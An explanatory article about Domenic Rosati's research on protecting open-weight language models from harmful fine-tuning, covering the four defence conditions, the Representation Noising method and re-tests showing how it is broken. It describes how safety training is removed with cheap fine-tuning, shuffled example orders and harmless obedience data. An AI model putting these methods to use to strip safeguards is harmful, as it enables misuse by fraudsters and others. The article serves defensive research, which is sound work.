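# Domenic Rosati on immunizing open models against harmful fine-tuning

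## The problem and the four conditions for a defence (early 2024)

Immunization against harmful fine-tuning is a line of AI safety research into how to publish a language model for anyone to download while making it resist later training for harmful purposes. Domenic Rosati, a computer scientist at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Canada, has worked on the problem with colleagues since 2024. Their first paper on it sets out four conditions that a defence would have to meet, but offers no serious defence itself. The group later judged its own defence, Representation Noising, by these conditions.

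### Open weights, safety training and fine-tuning

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. Billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, determine the result. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it or monitor what people do with it.

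Training sets the weights. At each step, a program runs the model on a few example texts and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted them. It then works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves them all slightly that way. The learning rate controls the size of the move, and one pass through all the examples is an epoch. A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, which takes most of the computing power. For safety training, the developer then trains it further on examples of refusals, or on people's ratings of its answers, until it declines to help with things like fraud or weapons.

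Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the most common form, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should learn to give. Businesses and researchers routinely use it to fit a general model to a special task, but it can also teach a model to stop refusing harmful requests, with little data or money. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), the paper in which Rosati and colleagues state their conditions, collects the early evidence. Yang and colleagues got past the refusals of eight models with 100 question-and-answer pairs. Lermen, Gade and colleagues brought the refusal rates of several of Meta's publicly released Llama 2 models close to zero for less than $200. Qi and colleagues found that even training on harmless dialogues can weaken refusals, so a user may damage a model's safeguards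 by accident.

There are several partial explanations of why so little training is enough. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called shallow safety alignment, in which safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, where the model starts to refuse or comply, and leaves deeper behaviour much as it was. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around abilities that the model keeps. Wei and colleagues traced safe behaviour to a small share of a network's neurons, but freezing those neurons did not stop the attacks. If these accounts are right, the knowledge behind a harmful answer stays in the weights, and the attacker only has to bring it back out.

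The problem remains open. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) starts from the same observation that a limited number of harmful examples can subvert safety training. In February 2026, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues wrote in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that no known method definitively prevents people from training open weights for harmful purposes.

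### Rosati's earlier work

Rosati came to AI safety from research on scientific text at scite, a company in Brooklyn, New York, that makes a citation index. The index shows the context in which one paper cites another and classifies the intent. Rosati and seven others described it in *scite* (Nicholson, Mordaunt and colleagues, 2021). In *SynSciPass*, Rosati (2022) tested a detector of machine-written scientific prose. The detector scored 99.6 out of 100 on the benchmark that had supplied its training data. On a mixture of human writing and machine translation it scored 52.0, which was no better than guessing.

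Rosati then became a doctoral student at Dalhousie under Hassan Sajjad and Frank Rudzicz, interested mainly in the safety of machine learning systems. Rosati is also affiliated with the Vector Institute, a Canadian centre for AI research, and taught high school computer science for four years.

One early project at Dalhousie studied model editing, a family of techniques for changing single facts in a model, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Researchers had judged such edits by the next few words after a prompt. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, a paper for the computational linguistics conference NAACL, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) instead asked edited models for whole passages. One passage was about the subject of the edit and another was about something closely related, such as the park where the tower stands. Human raters and automatic classifiers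 scored whether the passages reflected the edit, left other facts unchanged, avoided contradictions, stayed on topic and read naturally.

These scores were almost uncorrelated with results on the established short tests, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.05 for factual and internal consistency. ROME and MEMIT, two methods that write a new fact directly into the weights, made their edits reliably but disturbed other facts, which the paper calls factual drift. On a seven-point scale, factual consistency in passages about the edited subject fell from 3.5 in an unedited Llama 2 model to 1.9 with ROME and 2.0 with MEMIT. The human survey was small and its raters agreed only weakly, but later papers have been more critical of model editing. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that the usual tests leak the correct answer to the model during scoring, and *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*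 (2025) found that leading methods often succeed through shortcuts.

Editing also led Rosati towards the question behind immunization. In *Control Symmetry*, a post recruiting for a 2024 project at AI Safety Camp, a programme for collaborative research, Rosati observed that many techniques for making a model behave better work equally well in reverse. Researchers had used one such technique to reduce a model's power-seeking on a benchmark, but it could increase power-seeking just as well. Rosati asked whether anyone could find methods that work only in the good direction. A commenter expected, at best, methods that work slightly better in that direction than in reverse. Immunization is an attempt at this kind of asymmetry, since an immunized model should still learn harmless tasks but fail to learn harmful ones.

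### The vulnerability argument

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* bases its case for a defence on what it calls the vulnerability argument. However safe a model is when people use it, "if its safety guards can easily be removed the model is fundamentally unsafe." The word "easily" allows for defences that make the guards harder, but not impossible, to remove.

People do remove safeguards from open models. In February 2024 the group searched Hugging Face, a large website for sharing models, and got 267 results for "uncensored", 43 for "toxic" and 21 for "evil". Many of these models are for fiction or role-play, and the group found none trained explicitly for fraud or other crime. These counts are therefore better evidence of demand for unguarded models than of harm from them.

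The argument also assumes that attackers have no easier route, such as using an equally capable model with no safety training instead of attacking a defended one. In 2024, Rosati and colleagues assumed that developers would soon stop publishing unguarded models above a certain level of capability, but acknowledged that this assumption might be too strong.

In June 2024 they placed the argument within a wider programme, in posts on LessWrong, an online forum where much discussion of AI risk takes place. *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety* gives the programme its name. A domain is a set of behaviours that a dataset can exemplify, and the aim is to make training a network towards a chosen domain impossible, hard or expensive. Someone who wants a network with weights $\theta$ to imitate a domain $D$ runs the optimization

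$$\theta_D = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_D(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_D$ measures how badly the network imitates $D$. The defender looks for starting weights $\theta^*$ that make this optimization as difficult as possible, and that ideally keep the loss from ever falling below a threshold which the defender has fixed beforehand. After release, or after a theft, the defender has no further access to the model.

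Ordinary safety training covers inference time, when a model is used, and Rosati considers it and protection against harmful fine-tuning equally necessary. He presents the programme as one part of AI safety, not a general solution, because somebody still has to decide which domains to block. He also asks how a third party could certify that a published model has the protection. Regulators might one day require this certification before release. Rosati credits earlier work on "self-destructing models" by Henderson and colleagues with introducing the group to the idea.

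A commenter asked what attack budget Rosati's group had in mind. The group's own experiments had used one pass over 10,000 examples, which costs very little compared with building a model. The commenter wrote that a community bent on unlocking open models might have a million dollars or more, and that a state or a large terrorist group might spend 1 to 10 per cent of what it costs to train a model from scratch. The commenter saw no promising way to defend against attackers that rich. Rosati, replying as domenicrosati, called this a critical point and conceded that the attacks so far were "baby" sized, but named no figure. A defence of this sort would make no difference to groups that can train their own model. Rosati still thought it worth stopping everyone who can't, particularly in a future where the largest models cost billions and governments can trace who is training one. The reply leaves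 open how much an attacker has to spend to overcome a defence of a given strength, and without that figure it is hard to say what any defence is worth.

### The threat model

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets the same limit in its formal threat model. It assumes the attacker has too little compute to train a language model from scratch, and leaves better-resourced attackers to compute governance. The attacker has enough harmful examples to train on and, with open or stolen weights, can change anything about the model and how it trains. The defender can act only once, before release. Companies that offer fine-tuning on their own machines are better placed because they can filter the training data and monitor the result.

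The threat model excludes two related attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a finished model into answering a harmful request, without changing its weights. A backdoor is a trigger that someone plants before release and must keep hidden. Harmful fine-tuning happens after release and needs no concealment.

In symbols, the attacker looks for the weights that solve

$$\arg\min_{\theta[t]} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{\text{harmful}}} \, \mathcal{L}\big(M_{\theta[t]}(X),\, Y\big).$$

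Here $M$ is the model and $\theta[t]$ its weights after $t$ training steps, $X$ is a prompt from the harmful dataset, and $Y$ is the answer that the attacker wants. The attacker can train for at most $T$ steps. Because the formula counts steps, it treats a model's safety as a matter of how much training an attack needs. In 2026 Rosati and colleagues still excluded training from scratch, and by then they also distinguished a safety regime without a determined adversary from a security regime with one.

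### The four conditions

An immunized model, $M^*$, has to pass tests of resistance, stability, generalization and, optionally, trainability. The same invented example, with invented numbers, illustrates each test below. A developer is about to publish a chat model that refuses to write scam emails and wants it to keep refusing.

Resistance is the degree to which a defence prevents training towards harm. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness $f$, such as a toxicity classifier, and a threshold $\phi$, the most harm that the defender will accept. Strong resistance means that the model never crosses the threshold, however long the attacker trains:

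$$\forall t \in T: \; f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi.$$

Weak resistance only delays the crossing. The paper writes it as

$$\max_t \; f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi,$$

and the accompanying text makes the meaning clear: the defender wants the largest possible number of steps $t$ before harmfulness passes $\phi$, so that the attack costs more than the attacker can pay. In the invented example, $f$ is the share of scam requests that the model fulfils and $\phi$ is 0.1. The undefended model passes 0.1 after 50 steps of harmful training and the immunized one after 20,000. That is weak resistance, and it protects against anyone who cannot pay for 20,000 steps.

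Stability requires the immunized model to remain about as good at harmless work as the original. Let $M_0$ be the original model and $M^*_0$ the immunized one, both before any attack. With $g$ as a measure of capability and $D_{\text{ref}}$ as a reference dataset,

$$g(M^*_0, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M_0, D_{\text{ref}}).$$

In the invented example, the developer finds that the model answers 62 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly before immunization and 61 per cent after it, and is satisfied with that result. If accuracy fell to 30 per cent, the model would be useless and nobody would adopt the defence.

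A defence must generalize because the defender will almost never have the attacker's own examples. A defence built on one set of harmful samples, $D_{\text{harm}}$, should resist an attack that uses a separate set, $D'_{\text{harm}}$, where both come from the wider collection $D_{\text{harmful}}$. In-domain generalization means resisting attacks that use different examples of the same kind of harm. For instance, the invented developer immunizes the model with 1,000 scam emails, and the attacker trains it on other scam emails. Cross-domain generalization means resisting attacks that use a different kind of harm, as when the attacker trains the same model to write racial abuse. This is harder to achieve, and the paper leaves open how much of it is realistic to expect.

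Trainability requires that the immunized model can still learn harmless tasks at roughly the normal speed:

$$B^*(t_1) \approx B(t_2) \quad \text{with} \quad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $B^*(t_1)$ is the best result that the immunized model reaches on a harmless dataset in $t_1$ training steps, $B(t_2)$ is the best that the ordinary model reaches in $t_2$ steps, and $\epsilon$ is the delay that the defender tolerates. The paper writes each best result as a minimum of $g$, so $g$ must measure error here, although it measured capability in the stability condition. If the school in the invented example needs 420 steps to teach the immunized model to correct French homework and 400 to teach the original, the 20 extra steps are within an $\epsilon$ of 50.

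The paper makes trainability optional because a model that nobody can train at all is safe from harmful training. It still recommends trainability because people fine-tune open models for research and business, and if a defence hindered this, many with no bad intentions would want to undo it. Li and colleagues use the four conditions in their 2026 survey as a reference framework for defences that developers apply before release.

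A small demonstration in the paper's appendix shows why resistance alone proves little. The group trained a Llama 2 chat model to keep its loss low on refusals and high on harmful answers. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its replies from 1 to 5, and the threshold was the original model's average, 1.22. After 75 steps of harmful training, the immunized model still scored 1.22. But its replies had become strings of disconnected words, and it could no longer learn a harmless task. The group does not count the result as even weak resistance, because the attack was too short and too narrow.

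### How to test a defence

Rosati and colleagues consider two candidates for the threshold $\phi$. The stricter one is the harmfulness of the original, safety-trained model before any attack, so a defended model has to stay as safe as it was at release. The weaker one is the harmfulness of an undefended model after the same attack, and the defended model only has to be less harmful than that. They do not regard a model that meets only the weaker threshold as defended, though they accept it as an early research goal on difficult datasets. In the scam example, if the attacked original fulfils 80 per cent of scam requests and the attacked immunized model 75 per cent, the immunized model meets the weaker threshold but is still useful to a fraudster.

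Attacks in a test should vary widely in strength, because otherwise a researcher can report a success that holds only at one convenient setting. The paper recommends using large harmful datasets, many epochs, and learning rates that range from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to ruin it. It also calls for adaptive attacks, designed by someone who knows how the defence works, and says researchers should state the conditions under which their defence breaks. A theoretical guarantee, such as a lower bound on the number of samples an attacker needs, would be best. The group expected that only theory could establish strong resistance.

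To test stability, the paper recommends standard capability benchmarks over indirect measures of how well a model predicts text, and adds that immunization must not make a model easier to jailbreak. To test generalization, a researcher can leave one category of harm, such as animal abuse, out of the defence and then use it in an attack. Testing trainability requires harmless tasks that the model does badly at first, since improvement is otherwise hard to see. The paper also calls for harm measures that earlier research has validated, and acknowledges that its own GPT-4 ratings did not meet this standard.

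The framework covers only supervised fine-tuning. It leaves out reinforcement learning, model editing and preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. This is a substantial gap, because the group's own search of Hugging Face had found models whose makers used preference training to remove safeguards. The conditions also assume that a model is safe at release, which the group concedes is not yet true of language models in general.

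They also need agreement on what counts as harm, and datasets that exemplify it, which could help an attacker if they became public. In the formulas, the defender alone decides what counts as harm by choosing the harmful dataset, the measure $f$ and the threshold $\phi$. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of harm is contentious and may protect some groups at the expense of others.

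## Representation Noising and its reported results (May to December 2024)

Representation Noising, or RepNoise, was the group's first serious attempt at a defence that meets the four conditions. In *Representation noising prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) describe how to change a model's weights before release so that harmful training has less to build on. They posted the paper in May 2024 and revised it until October, by which time it was listed as *Representation Noising*. It appeared that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

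RepNoise is based on the view that safety training hides a model's harmful abilities without removing them. Part of the evidence is a study by Lee and colleagues, which *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* summarizes. They found that safety training left the components responsible for toxic text in place in GPT-2 medium, a small older model. The training had only shifted the model's activations away from those components, and shifting them back restored the toxicity. Li and colleagues accordingly group RepNoise with defences that target how easily an attacker can recover harmful information, as well as what a model says at release.

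### How the loss works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in the Llama 2 model that the group used. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output, and the model predicts the next word from the last layer's activations. A text's activations are its representation. RepNoise is meant to make the representations of harmful text uninformative in every layer.

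The paper measures this with mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For an input text $X$ and its representation $Z$, it is

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z),$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the text and $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. Suppose, as an invented example, that the input is one of eight equally likely texts, which makes the uncertainty 3 bits. If the representation identifies the text exactly, the mutual information is 3 bits. If it looks like the same random noise whichever text went in, the mutual information is zero. By removing harmful information, the group means reducing $I(Z;Y)$, where $Y$ is the harmful answer, until the representation no longer suffices to predict that answer.

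The training loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha \cdot \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta \cdot \ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

The stability loss is the ordinary prediction error on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's abilities. The ascent loss is the prediction error on harmful answers. This term has a minus sign, so training raises the error, a technique called gradient ascent. The noise loss measures how far the representations of harmful text are from Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the noise and ascent terms, respectively.

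Without the noise term, this is the adversarial loss from the group's small demonstration in February 2024. Gradient ascent makes harmful answers less likely, but a model can achieve that by changing mainly its last layers. The paper explains the gap with a standard result, the data processing inequality:

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z).$$

The output can reveal no more about the input than the representations do, but the representations can hold much more than the output reveals. The early layers may therefore keep what a harmful answer needs, and an attacker has only the last layers to repair. The noise term acts on the larger quantity, $I(X;Z)$. In theory it is

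$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(Z \mid X)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,\mathbf{I})\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two probability distributions and $\mathcal{N}(0,\mathbf{I})$ is Gaussian noise. At zero, every harmful text produces the same distribution of activations, so the activations reveal nothing about the text. Since the true distribution is unknown, the group estimates the difference from samples, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy.

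The program applies the noise and ascent terms at each layer. It needs examples that pair each harmful question with both a harmful answer and a refusal. It masks the question because the model must still understand a harmful request to refuse it.

In the paper's pseudocode, the constant $\alpha$ weights the ascent term and $\beta$ weights the noise term, but in its formula they are swapped. The main model used $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, so it is unclear which term had 1,000 times the weight of the other.

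### What the theorem claims

Theorem 1 is about how likely training is to get from the released weights to harmful ones. It borrows a model from Achille and colleagues, who treat fine-tuning as movement across a landscape where each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. The attacker starts at $\theta_0$ and wants to reach $\theta_*$, where the loss on harmful data is lowest. In the simplified form that the paper uses, the probability of arriving by step $t_*$ is

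$$p(\theta_*, t_* \mid \theta_0, 0) \approx e^{-[\mathcal{L}(\theta_*) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_0)]} \int_{\theta_0}^{\theta_*} e^{-\int_0^{t_*} \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\,dt}\, d\theta(t).$$

The factor before the integral depends on the difference in loss between the two locations. The integral adds up the possible paths between them and depends on the gradients along those paths. According to the theorem, this probability is smallest when the starting weights minimize $I(X;Z)$ for the harmful data.

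The proof uses an earlier result that $I(Z;Y)$ falls when a model's prediction error rises. According to the proof, a higher initial error puts the harmful weights further away and makes the gradients larger, and both make training less likely to reach those weights. The data processing inequality then links this to $I(X;Z)$.

The argument has several gaps. The simplified formula leaves out the randomness of training and sets another term, the divergence of the gradients, to zero, although the group concedes that this term might play a major role. The proof also assumes the converse of the earlier result. In the formula as printed, a higher starting loss makes the factor before the integral larger, which would make the harmful weights easier to reach. Weak resistance concerns the number of training steps an attacker needs, but even a sound version of the argument would only rank starting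 points. The theorem explains why the group chose this loss, but the case for RepNoise depends on the experiments.

### Resistance to harmful training

The main experiment used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and BeaverTails, a dataset of about 334,000 question-and-answer pairs that crowdworkers labelled safe or unsafe. Its unsafe pairs cover 14 kinds of harm, such as violent crime and animal abuse. The group trained defended and undefended models on 1,000 or 10,000 unsafe pairs at three learning rates, then asked them 300 new harmful questions. A classifier trained on BeaverTails gave each answer a harmfulness score from 0 to 1.

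| Learning rate and number of examples | No defence | Extra safety training | Adversarial loss | Security Vectors | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lowest rate, 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Lowest rate, 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Middle rate, 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Middle rate, 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
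| Highest rate, 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Highest rate, 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

Extra training on refusals gave no protection, which fits the diagnosis that ordinary safety training is superficial. Security Vectors, a method by Zhou and colleagues, did slightly better than RepNoise at the lowest learning rate and much worse at the others. It also requires the defender to control the attacker's training, so it could not protect a published model. RepNoise was the only method that resisted all six attacks.

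These are best-case figures, because the defence used the same examples as the attack. When the group defended with 5,000 random examples and attacked with 5,000 others, the scores were between 0.08 and 0.12, so the overlap seems to have mattered little.

The result looks weaker against the stricter threshold from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, which here is the original model's 0.05. RepNoise ends 0.03 to 0.08 above that threshold after all six attacks. It passes only the weaker threshold, which the later paper uses to count a defence as successful. That paper still presents RepNoise as fulfilling all four conditions, while the group's forum post, also titled *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, describes it as fulfilling them "(somewhat)".

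The excess is small compared with a rise to 0.74, and the classifier makes errors, but a second measure also showed an increase. When a GPT-4-class model rated answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, the original model averaged 1.23 before the attack. After the strongest attack in the table, the RepNoise model averaged 1.81 and the undefended one 4.27. RepNoise prevented most of the harm in this experiment, but the model was not quite as safe as it was at release.

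RepNoise also passed the stricter threshold in a second experiment, on toxic text. To attack the models, the group trained them on 351 toxic continuations of short prompts, then rated their output with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. The original model scored 0.24 before the attack and between 0.40 and 0.74 after it. With RepNoise, the scores after the attack were 0.00, 0.05 and 0.07.

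Some larger and smaller models also passed on the BeaverTails questions. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored at most 0.05 after an attack, compared with 0.07 for the original. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5, a Chinese open-weight model, scored at most 0.01, compared with 0.08. The group found that these low scores often came from models whose output had collapsed into nonsense. Such models are harmless, but they have not learned to keep refusing. When asked about stealing corn, for example, one attacked Qwen model produced a string of near-repetitions about corn.

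### Capability, harmless training and unseen harms

To test stability, the group ran standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reasoning, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, and reported that RepNoise did not degrade general capability. It did make the model more cautious with the safe prompts in XSTest, which only sound dangerous. Full compliance with them fell from 88 to 71 per cent, mostly because of partial refusals, where the model answers but adds an ethical objection. The group calls the increase in refusals small, though ordinary users would probably notice a drop of 17 percentage points. RepNoise had no significant effect on demographic bias or on the success of jailbreaks.

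To test trainability, the group chose five tasks from GEM, a benchmark for text generation. In each, the model turns a description into a structured record, such as turning a sentence about a pub into fields for its name, price range and customer rating. Llama 2 does these tasks badly without training, which the test requires. The group found that the defended model could still learn them with the same training set-up as in the attacks. Most of the GEM datasets were larger than the attack set, which could have made learning easier, but training also worked on one with only about 5,100 examples.

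To test generalization, the group left five kinds of harm out of the defence: crime, privacy violations, toxicity, violence and sexually explicit material. They then attacked the models with 1,000 examples of each. Undefended models scored between 0.40 and 0.81, and RepNoise models between 0.00 and 0.14. This is good evidence of protection against unfamiliar topics, but all the examples came from BeaverTails, a dataset in which one language model wrote the answers.

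Protection largely disappeared when the attack data came from a different dataset than the defence data. HEx-PHI is a separate set of 330 harmful questions, similar to those in BeaverTails but with some different categories, such as malware. After an attack with only 100 HEx-PHI examples, a model defended with BeaverTails scored 0.74. It scored 0.06 after the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples, so the difference came from the data, not the training procedure. When the group added the other 230 HEx-PHI examples to the defence, the score fell to 0.01.

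Results were similar when the defence and the attack used different tasks, question answering and toxic text generation. A model defended with BeaverTails question-answering data had toxicity scores of 0.63 to 0.68 after training on toxic continuations, and at the lowest learning rate it did worse than an undefended model. A defence built on toxic text stopped the weakest BeaverTails attack but not the stronger ones. The group considers this an expected limitation of current neural networks and tells defenders to collect examples from every domain they want to block. This is hard to do for a published model because the attacker chooses the training data after release.

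### Evidence for depth

Rosati and colleagues attribute the resistance to "depth", meaning that RepNoise removes harmful information from all the layers, not just the last few. They first compared weights layer by layer with those of a harmfully trained model. The differences were concentrated in the last layers for the adversarial loss and spread more evenly for RepNoise. They acknowledge that weight changes alone are hard to interpret.

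A more direct test froze some layers, so that RepNoise could not change them, and then repeated the attacks.

| Layers frozen during the defence | Lowest rate, 1,000 | Lowest rate, 10,000 | Middle rate, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
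| No defence applied | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Freezing layers 0 to 10 removed the defence entirely, which is strong evidence that RepNoise has to change the early layers. The score of 0.67 with only the last layer frozen is odd, since freezing layers 20 to 31 did not cause similar damage. The method's instability from one run to the next may explain it.

Another test removed terms from the loss. Without the noise term, the model still resisted the weakest attack, scoring 0.08, but it scored 0.71 under the strongest. Without the gradient ascent term, it scored at least 0.74 under every attack tested. The noise term therefore helps against stronger attacks, but only alongside gradient ascent.

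It is less certain that RepNoise actually removes information about harm. The group tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to tell from a layer's activations whether a text is harmful. The probes should do worse if the information is gone. They did worse, by a statistically significant margin, on an earlier RepNoise model trained with $\beta = 4$. On a model with the main setting, $\beta = 0.001$, average accuracy fell by only 0.003, which was not significant. Yet $\beta = 0.001$ gave the stronger defence in the group's tests of different settings, with a harmfulness score of 0.12 after the strongest attack, compared with 0.65 for $\beta = 4$. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing information explains the resistance.

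A probe is an imperfect test of that idea because it detects whether a model can recognize harm, not whether it can produce it, and even a model that refuses harmful requests has to recognize them. But the probes do support the original diagnosis. Harmful training did not raise their accuracy on undefended models, which suggests that the attacks use information already in the model rather than adding more.

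### Limits the group reported

Stronger attacks defeat RepNoise. Training on the same 10,000 examples at a higher learning rate than in the main experiment raised the harmfulness score to 0.74, and a second pass over the data at the main experiment's highest rate also succeeded. Cost is not much of an obstacle to attackers either. The group estimated that the attack in the main experiment took 26 minutes and cost at most half as much as applying RepNoise, which took about two hours of rented computing and cost 2.80 Canadian dollars.

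The defence also depends heavily on its settings. Doubling the learning rate used to apply it raised the score after the strongest main attack from 0.12 to 0.74, and applying it for two passes instead of one raised the score to 0.78. Results also varied widely with the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the chance elements of training. In one comparison, seed 42, which the group used throughout, gave 0.11, while seeds 7 and 17 gave 0.75 and 0.77. The paper contradicts this elsewhere by describing seed 17 as more resistant than the standard seed. Because of this sensitivity, the group did not average its main results over seeds. The main table therefore shows what RepNoise can do after an extensive search for good settings, and a developer should not expect the same results from a single attempt.

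The defence needs many paired examples, and the pairing makes them expensive to collect. With 1,000 pairs instead of 10,000, scores after an attack ranged from 0.28 to 0.73. The method also needs a model that is already safe. It lowered the harmfulness of a version of Llama 2 without safety training from 0.58 to 0.08, but an attack at the lowest learning rate raised it to 0.63.

The paper's claim that RepNoise successfully defended against two attacks by Qi and colleagues is generous. The first attack trains a model on ten harmless dialogues in which the assistant is absolutely obedient. On a scale from 1 to 5, it raised the harmfulness of the undefended model to 4.2 and that of the RepNoise model to 3.4, which is still far from safe. The second attack trains on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, after which the RepNoise model was more harmful than the undefended one, at 2.13 against 1.68.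 RepNoise therefore did not solve the problem of users accidentally weakening a model's safeguards.

Many of these weaknesses arise because the attack that happens differs from the one the defender prepared for. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) examines the same problem in later methods that train against a simulated attacker. The group was open about the danger in 2024. It presented a poster on *Representation Noising* at NeurIPS on 12 December, and the slides for the paper include the warning "RepNoise Can be Broken!" beside the main results.

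## Re-tests of Representation Noising (December 2024 to February 2026)

Rosati's group had warned that attacks stronger than those in its main experiment would defeat RepNoise. In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton University and Google reported that the original attacks could also defeat it if someone ran them several times. Their paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, was published in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Peter Henderson, one of the researchers, had led the work on self-destructing models that gave Rosati's group the idea for its programme.

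Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if removing it by changing the weights is impossible or much harder than usual. They treat durability as a security problem, so a defence has to hold against the worst attack within its threat model. They picked RepNoise and a rival defence, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) by Tamirisa and colleagues, because both teams had clearly defined their threat models and stated what would count as failure. Both defences failed in similar ways.

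### Running the same attack more than once

Qi and colleagues downloaded the RepNoise model that Rosati's group had released and repeated the six attacks from the main experiment with the group's code, data and harmfulness classifier. The original program always presented the training examples in the same order and had no other source of randomness, so every run of an attack gave the same result. The team's only change was to shuffle the examples. They ran each attack five times on the defended model and five times on the undefended one.

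The re-test reproduced the published scores with shuffling switched off. With shuffling on, scores varied widely across the five runs, though the published scores still fell within their range. At the middle and highest learning rates, where the original paper had reported no score above 0.13, the worst run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

The order of the examples matters because training adjusts the weights after each small batch, so the early batches determine where the later ones start. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack succeeds with 30 per cent of possible orders. A researcher who tests one fixed order has a 70 per cent chance of seeing the defence hold. Running the program again gives exactly the same result, which can look like confirmation. With five random orders, the chance of at least one success is

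$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

An attacker can try several orderings of the training data and keep the most harmful model, so security depends on the worst run. Rosati and colleagues had treated their method's sensitivity to the random seed mainly as an obstacle to finding a good defence. It is also a problem after release, because the attacker then controls the random elements of training.

Next, Qi and colleagues replaced the group's custom training code with a widely used, mature Hugging Face library. The attacks became more consistent, and the model defended with RepNoise ended up about as harmful as the undefended one.

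The main text of their paper describes the training code as the only difference between the two sets of runs, but the appendix lists others. The original code counted prediction errors on the questions and on the filler that pads short examples, as well as on the harmful answers, so the attack was less focused than it should have been. The models also used different methods of choosing words in the two sets of runs when they answered the test questions, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Rosati and colleagues used the same library in 2024 for their small attack with 100 BeaverTails examples, which the defended model resisted, so the library alone does not defeat RepNoise.

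Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3 per cent of the test set, which Rosati's group had described as unseen, appeared in the data for the defence and the attack. They kept this overlap in their main runs to stay close to the original experiment, then repeated the attacks with up to 4,986 new examples and tested the models on 699 separate questions covering all 14 kinds of harm. RepNoise again made no significant difference, so the overlap does not explain why it failed. This check used the new training code, under which RepNoise had already failed, so it does not show how much the overlap had raised the original scores.

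### Whether RepNoise removes information

Qi and colleagues also dispute the explanation that RepNoise works by removing information about harm from the model's representations. They argue that if a defence had truly removed what a model needs for a task, later training on data unrelated to that task should not restore the ability.

To test this, they trained the released model separately on two sets of 100 examples, neither of which contains a harmful question or answer. One set teaches the model to act as an absolutely obedient assistant. The other contains ordinary instructions that He and colleagues had identified as especially likely to weaken safeguards. After training on either set, the RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. They repeated each experiment five times and measured the results on BeaverTails, HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench, a test with 450 harmful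 instructions in 45 categories. The training used less computing than the larger attacks in the original experiment.

This test is cleaner than an ordinary attack because the model could not have learned harmful answers from 100 harmless examples. Rosati and colleagues had found that RepNoise made harmful text less probable fairly evenly across the layers, and that a successful attack returned those probabilities to about the level of an attacked undefended model. But that attack used 10,000 harmful examples, so the model might have learned the harmful answers from scratch.

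The result does not prove that the original harmful representations survived intact, because a model may be able to construct some harmful answers from ordinary knowledge. Advice on stealing from a cash register, for example, requires little beyond what harmless text contains. But the result does show that the model kept enough to produce harmful answers after a little unrelated training, and the practical purpose of removing information was to prevent this.

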